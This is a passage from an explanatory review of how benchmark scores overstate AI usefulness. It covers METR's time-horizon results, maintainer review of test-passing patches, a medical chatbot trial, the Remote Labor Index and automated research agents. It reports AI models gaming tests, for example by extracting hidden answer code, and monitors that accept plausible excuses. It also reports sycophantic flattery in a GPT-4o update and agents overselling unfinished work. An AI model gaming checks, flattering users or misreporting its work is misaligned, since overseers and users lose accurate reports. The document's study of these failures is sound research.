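Other AI models miss much of this behaviour. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for gaming, and the models caught 86–89% of cases in the LiveCodeBench version but only 42–65% in the more complex SWE-bench version. In some of the missed cases, the monitor accepted a plausible excuse for the code, such as compatibility with older software. Even a patch that passes the tests without gaming them may fail a maintainer's review.

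### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, gaming made METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI ability, almost unusable for a leading model. The measure is based on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. A model's time horizon is METR's estimate of how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

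METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gamed its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated Sol's time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of gamed attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
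| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two properly, fails two and games six. Its estimated success rate is 20% if the gamed attempts count as failures, 50% if the researchers leave them out, and 80% if they count as successes.

Counting the gamed attempts as failures assumes the model would have failed them all without the shortcut, and counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Excluding them assumes it would have done about as well as it did on similar tasks it didn't game. For Sol, excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

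METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest and far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. The time horizon therefore can't show whether Sol was better or worse at long tasks than earlier models.

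Gaming also makes it harder to compare models over time. If a new model is more able than the last but games more tasks, METR's usual rule could make it look less able. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because it counts any gaming that METR failed to detect as success. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models game the tasks, which fits ImpossibleBench's results.

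METR judged Sol's ability using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Effects beyond the gamed task

All these studies measured quality only on the kind of task the system was gaming. Yang and colleagues tested the medical model on medical questions and the science model on research questions, so they would not have noticed if either had got worse at translation. METR and ImpossibleBench tested only coding and related technical work. Their results don't show whether a model that games coding tests has also lost skills that no grader measures.

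Some evidence suggests that gaming affects a model's behaviour on other tasks. Rogero describes an Anthropic experiment in which learning to game rewards made a model much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable worked better, though researchers don't fully understand why.

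Deception and sabotage are changes in a model's behaviour, not its abilities. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce also found transcripts of real coding sessions in which agents oversold their work, but that doesn't show a loss of skill either. To test for such a loss, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a loophole in its reward and one without, and compare them on tasks that neither reward covers.

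## Whether work that passes tests is usable

An AI system can pass a test without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. SWE-bench Verified, for example, scores code only by its hidden tests, some of which OpenAI found to be flawed. The maintainers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program working, and tests may check none of this. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept code that had passed tests.

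### Asking maintainers about code that passed

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

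The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same problems, without knowing who or what had written any patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. So a maintainer's rejection doesn't prove a patch is unusable. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

The gaps METR published imply that the five models passed the tests on an average of 57.6% of the problems, and that maintainers accepted their patches on 22.7%. The adjusted acceptance rate and the gap are then

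22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4

57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2.

Before the adjustment, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would accept. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. On the adjusted figures, maintainers would reject about 42% of the patches that passed, which METR describes as roughly half.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard error doesn't account for this. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 55% and 81%. The gap would shrink to 16 points at 55% and grow to 30 at 81%, so it would be substantial either way.

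METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate of wrongly rejected patches, and OpenAI's audit suggests the rate may be much higher. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failed patches, the true gap is smaller.

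### Why maintainers rejected the patches

Some rejections were for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the rest of the project. Others were more serious, because the patch had broken something else in the project or hadn't fixed the bug at all.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many problems that earlier models had failed, but its patches for those problems still fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the quality of its code was substantially worse.

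Maintainers' strictness about style can't explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower standard, counting a patch as good enough if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half of their test scores.

The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR included only models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

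METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length and METR had to extrapolate.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better prompts and other elicitation could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. A study could test this by giving the models the maintainers' comments and counting how many patches become acceptable after a revision. Patches that fail only on style would probably be easy to repair, while those that never fixed the bug might need a new solution.

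### Chatbots and people with medical questions

Medical exams leave out the conversation with the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK to test how much this matters. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

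Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

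| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the control group, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

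Part of the loss came from people giving the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Across all the conversations, the three models named a relevant condition 66–73% of the time, compared with 91–99% when they were given the whole scenario.

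A larger loss came when people left the models' useful suggestions out of their final answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, but in less than 34.5% of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were right. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

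The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Existing tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on medical exam questions about the same topics as the scenarios, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones. A developer who relied on them would therefore have overestimated how useful the chatbot was.

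The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models also date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions could draw out some of the missing information, but people would still have to recognise the right suggestion. Better exam scores could hardly have helped, since the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts.

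### Freelance projects judged by a client's standard

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) to test AI agents on complete freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that involve physical work, take a long time to show results, or produce output that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. They then bought past projects from experienced freelancers, mostly on Upwork, and kept 240 after several rounds of checks.

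Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's finished product. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. The benchmark excludes work that requires talking to the client, so it can't detect the kind of breakdown that occurred in the medical trial.

The researchers first tried scoring the projects with detailed checklists, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They replaced the checklists with a single question, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief as well as the freelancer's. Three evaluators independently compare the two pieces of work for each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

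In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found 45.6% of the agents' work poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

The best rate has since risen more than sixfold. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% in July, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, or 38 projects, for the leader, Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 has 8.3% and GPT-5.5 has 6.3%.

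Some of the increase may come from better elicitation. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project at launch. The limit for newer models was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and they had a computer with more than 30 professional programs installed. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The published scores don't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models.

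The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. The judge's settings came from tests on earlier models, where it matched the human evaluators' average, but it rated newer models' work far too generously.

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

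One project was to produce images of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's image looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model supplied with it was crude and malformed. A judge can only notice this by opening the 3D model in the right program and examining it, which current agents do badly. The AI judge still ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order as people did, so it could be useful for comparing them.

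Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. They failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. A time horizon like METR's depends on longer tasks being harder, so it doesn't suit this kind of work.

Even a much higher automation rate wouldn't mean AI could take over freelancers' jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI and two similar benchmarks to come with real usefulness. But they point out that the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas someone in a job often has to work out what the task is.

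### Research questions without an answer key

AI agents have beaten experts at some research tasks with a fixed metric, such as making a small language model train faster, but a large part of research is working out what to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such metric. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result as they would a submission to a leading AI conference. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer and the graders have spent months on the same question.

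The researchers used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from data tables. For each paper's research question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access.

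Both agents managed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but didn't help with the experiments. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

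The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors first tried, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few possible signals of distribution shift, found none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion a "huge leap".

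More time or money probably wouldn't have made the papers acceptable, because the agents used less than half of their model budgets. They also got plenty of criticism from another AI agent, which reviewed the drafts over many rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but the papers needed better experiments.

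Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers like this one could provide a reward for training agents to do research. Someone would first have to show that the reviewers can recognise a good paper, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, so deliberate gaming doesn't explain the result. The agents started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when the evidence went against them.

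The contrast between good engineering and poor research judgement fits Karpathy's expectation that AI will progress fastest where a program can check the result. However, judging which ideas are worth pursuing is also one of the hardest parts of research for people, so the study can't show whether the poor judgement came from the difficulty of the task or from a lack of training on it.

### How far to trust the judges

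These studies replaced an automatic check with human judgement or human users, which introduces other errors. The table compares how they dealt with those errors.

| | Who judged the work | Did the judges know it came from AI? | Human comparison | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Four maintainers | Not told | 47 human patches, reviewed in the same way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Medical trial | Answer key written by doctors | Not relevant | People without a chatbot | GPT-4o |
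| RLI | Three evaluators per project | Yes | The freelancer's work, used as the standard | Claude Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the original papers | Yes | None graded | GPT-5.6 Sol |

A maintainer who distrusts AI might reject good code because a model wrote it. METR's study reduced this risk by concealing who wrote each patch, and it included human patches to show how strict the maintainers were in general. The concealment was imperfect, because AI code often has a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the projects. A maintainer who recognised a human patch might have judged it more leniently, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

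RLI has no human baseline like METR's 68%. Its evaluators compare each attempt with the original freelancer's work, so nobody knows how often they would accept a second freelancer's attempt at the same project. If they accepted only 68%, as METR's maintainers did, dividing by that rate would raise Fable 5's score from 15.8% to about 23%. Fable 5 would still fail most projects, but people might not reach 100% either.

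The agreement between RLI's evaluators is also weak evidence that they can recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but nearly all of the work was unacceptable, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. This matters more as the agents improve, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall. They rechecked every success, which protects against scores that are too high but not too low.

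Research reviewers are even less consistent. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Blind review is also a weak test of AI research because a developer can submit many generated papers and announce only the acceptances. When one paper by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, the developers disclosed that they had submitted three.

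Shadow evaluation avoids both problems but has its own bias, since the graders may prefer the approach they took themselves. This bias would matter a great deal for a borderline paper, but here the scores were at or near the bottom of the scale, both graders were confident, and the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The study is good evidence that these agents failed at these questions, but it covers only two papers, so it is much weaker evidence about AI research in general.

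### Results from newer models

Expert review is slow, so the models in a study are often out of date when it appears. The newest model in METR's study was about six months old at publication, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that the study left out the stronger GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, argues that even two- to tenfold gaps in performance close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months.

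At that pace, the time horizon based on maintainers' judgments would take 8 to 16 months to rise from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8 minutes to the 50 minutes measured by the tests. But the test-based horizon would also grow over that period. If both doubled equally fast, models would become much more useful, but the tests would still overstate their usefulness by the same factor.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They also plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no RLI score for GPT-6 Astra or for any Claude model after Fable 5.

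In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave more recent models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as human work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. A chart that meets most of the criteria can still be unusable if one number is wrong, so this doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

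Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) cover far more kinds of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. However, they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out the animation, architecture and 3D design in RLI.

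## What developers and users reported about deployed systems

Researchers decide what to test before a study begins, so they can miss problems they didn't think of. People who use a system every day run into such problems, and sometimes the developer confirms them. But someone who finds a model's writing clumsy is more likely to post about it than someone who finds it fine, so complaints don't show how common a problem is. A new version also tends to differ from the old one in many ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour.

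### GPT-5.2 and the neglect of writing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and promoted it for professional work. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists improvements in spreadsheets, presentations, code, long documents and tool use. At a developer town hall the next month, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025.

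Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes Altman's reply about the model's writing: "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he still thought it had good reason to. But he said the company's capacity was limited and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". He hoped later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. He wasn't proposing a separate model for writing, because he expected general-purpose models to dominate and thought even coding models should write well.

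Developers seldom admit a trade-off this openly. The trade-off fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks, with OpenAI as the worker. However, Altman said that OpenAI had neglected writing, not that training in coding had damaged it. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 may also differ in size, pre-training data and design, and Altman mentioned no comparison of models that differed only in their technical training.

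Independent tests don't clearly show a decline. NC-Bench's *openai/gpt-5.2*, from a benchmark for writing software, gives the model 57.9% for creative writing, its lowest category, and 100% for mathematics, but the writing tasks may be harder. For avoiding words typical of AI prose, NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* gives GPT-5 a score of 74.3%, GPT-5.1 63.5% and GPT-5.2 61.7%, so most of the drop came before GPT-5.2. All three scores are far above the average of 31.8%, though a text can avoid these words and still be hard to read.

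GPT-5.2 did well on other tests. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts it third on EQ Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Ammon News' *GPT-5.2 vs Grok 4* reports a creative-writing rating of 1675.5, compared with 1268.6 for Grok 4.1, but warns that its benchmark scores had not been independently verified. None of these figures includes GPT-4.5, the model users preferred. The complaints may concern something these tests don't measure, such as how easy a long technical answer is to read, or they may come from a minority who liked the older style.

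GPT-5.2 had weak points besides writing. At its release, it ranked second of 151 models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Yet Mowshowitz reports that its net score on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, was −4, down from GPT-5.1's 2. He also reports that its score on a test of physics reasoning fell from 5% to 0%. OpenAI had concentrated on reasoning, so neglect is a poor explanation for the drop in physics.

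Wilkins's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* quotes a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who complained that GPT-5.2 had a flatter tone and was worse at translation. Gupta also found that it forgot details and misread cross-references in contracts and untidy notes, although OpenAI had advertised better understanding of long documents. This is one person's experience, but it suggests a distribution-shift test that asks the same questions about clean and messy versions of a document.

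There is little evidence that later models recovered. Aigazine reports that a later ChatGPT version of GPT-5.2 gained 40 points on Arena's text ranking. If the points work like chess ratings, Arena's visitors would choose the new version over the old one about 56% of the time. Visitors make all kinds of requests, so the gain may have little to do with writing. It also doesn't show whether the new version matched GPT-4.5.

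### The flattering GPT-4o update

Votes from users are also a risky guide to quality, because people sometimes prefer an answer that flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and praised them whether or not they were right. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case that Bloomberg had reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

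In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a few days later. OpenAI trains each ChatGPT model on a combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each reward affects what the model learns. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

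Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total, 1.25 to 1.15, if user ratings count half as much as the main reward, but the flattering answer leads by 1.6 to 1.5 if the two count equally. The lead changes when user ratings count three-quarters as much as the main reward. OpenAI didn't give the real weights.

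The model went through several checks before launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The user trial was not an independent check, because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to raise. In the terms of Gao and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI was looking at a proxy score and had no gold score for sycophancy.

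Expert testers could have checked the model for sycophancy, a risk OpenAI staff had discussed for some time. But hands-on testing didn't explicitly include it, and some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the model's good metrics. It relied on the metrics and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

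The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI saw from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when user trials look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates.

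GPT-4o's flattery is better evidence about the effects of training than GPT-5.2's writing is. The earlier version of GPT-4o gave more balanced answers, so the update probably caused the flattery. But OpenAI rolled back the whole update, so the rollback can't show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't describe a training run with only that reward removed.

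### Agents that oversell unfinished work

Users noticed the flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A false claim to have finished a long task is harder to notice because someone has to check the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described such claims in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often skipped parts of large tasks, played down problems and reported success.

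In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and to rewrite it in an asynchronous style, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, the model wrote that it had kept the old versions for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, the model said it had not.

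In another case, he asked for a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the model included the answer to an intermediate step in the question. It showed him a neat sample without mentioning the fault, but identified it as soon as he asked about any issues. He also asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment as a small research project, and it skipped substantial parts without mentioning the omissions.

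The answers to direct questions suggest that the models could often recognise the failures they had left out. This evidence is weakened because, as Greenblatt also noticed, a model sometimes takes a request to look for issues as a hint that there must be one.

Greenblatt's explanation is that developers use reinforcement learning on tasks they can't grade reliably. If a grader notices when a model tries a difficult step and fails, but not when it skips the step, training favours skipping it and writing a confident report. The models did tend to skip the parts that were harder and less straightforward to check. Some people told Greenblatt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less but handles vaguely specified tasks less well. He suspects that Anthropic trains its models more on tasks that are hard to grade, which may make them better at such tasks but also more prone to exaggerate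 what they have done.

Part of the problem is that a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6, which has a limit of 1 million, left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but it often began to wrap up at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of that limit. The limit also doesn't explain why a model would fail to mention what it had left undone.

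Better elicitation helped only partly. Before the model could stop, Greenblatt made it work through a checklist, consult a second AI as a reviewer, and print a sentence saying it had completed everything. It sometimes printed the sentence with work still unfinished. Its reports also misled the reviewers, and runs in which it cheated could look better than runs in which it achieved more. He estimates that in the worst cases his measures solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another.

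Greenblatt acknowledges that his use is unusual. He gives agents very large tasks and leaves them to work alone, and he expects much less of this behaviour when people closely supervise ordinary programming. He often couldn't tell whether an agent lacked skill or was tending to make its work look good. His comparison of the two models is rough because he changed what he was working on at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. However, Transluce found similar overselling.

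Most replies to his post accepted the observations but disputed what they meant. One employee of an AI company, who had described current models as "pretty aligned", now thought the behaviour was more common than before. He argued that it comes from simple learned habits, which are easier to detect than a deliberate plan to deceive. Another reader described Claude breaking a test several times a week and then calling it a "pre-existing failure". Others pointed out that Anthropic claimed Opus 4.7, released soon after the post, improved on several of these problems.

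Another reply was that some work is hard to check only at first. A strategy memo, for example, makes predictions that people can compare with events six months later, and a developer could use such delayed results as a reward. This wouldn't help with work whose quality experts still dispute years later, and Greenblatt expects the problem to last in that kind of work. For tasks like his own, he put the chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would be almost eliminated at about 45%.

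### Research that people grade badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, applies this worry to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI companies hope to hand more of this research to AI agents. The paper argues that these agents could produce convincing but false evidence that a new model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone.

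Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. People may still judge a fuzzy task well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues include writing among the fuzzy tasks people can judge well, and think that models write well because people can provide a reliable training signal. If so, OpenAI could improve GPT-5.2's writing by giving it more attention. However, the GPT-4o update shows that users' ratings of a conversation can be biased.

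Fuzzy tasks are difficult when people make systematic errors in judging them, because training then pushes a model towards whatever the raters wrongly approve of. The remaining mistakes are the ones people are least likely to catch.

One such task is to decide what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely try. Another is to combine evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose the odds that a model is safe start even, and ten papers each double them. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is 33%. Treating the papers as independent would then make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if every paper were correct within its stated uncertainty.

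People make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The researchers expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because agents trained on the same data may share blind spots and partly because the errors may not look like human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so let the model know it is being tested. Scientists usually correct their mistakes through further work, but a company might discover that its safety assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous model.

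The evidence for this argument is indirect. The paper cites Greenblatt's account and rates of cheating on impossible coding tasks, but people detected those failures, and the argument is about failures they would miss. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also withdrew their more marketable claims when results contradicted them, so agents don't always oversell research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which non-experts would supervise an agent on tasks that only experts can judge, and experts would then count the errors the non-experts missed.

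### Automated researchers with a score to raise

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported a success for automated alignment research. An earlier paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had reported that AI agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

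Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, hallucination, reward hacking and sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, but public benchmarks for it now exist, which is why the study included it. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see one another's scores and build on the best methods.

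Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore counts as 75%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 0% would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easier benchmarks.

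For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all the tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and another grades the result. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests, so wide coverage mattered.

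The agents' methods also outperformed those proposed by 28 human researchers, whose ideas addressed seven of the failures. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the researchers 20%. But the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

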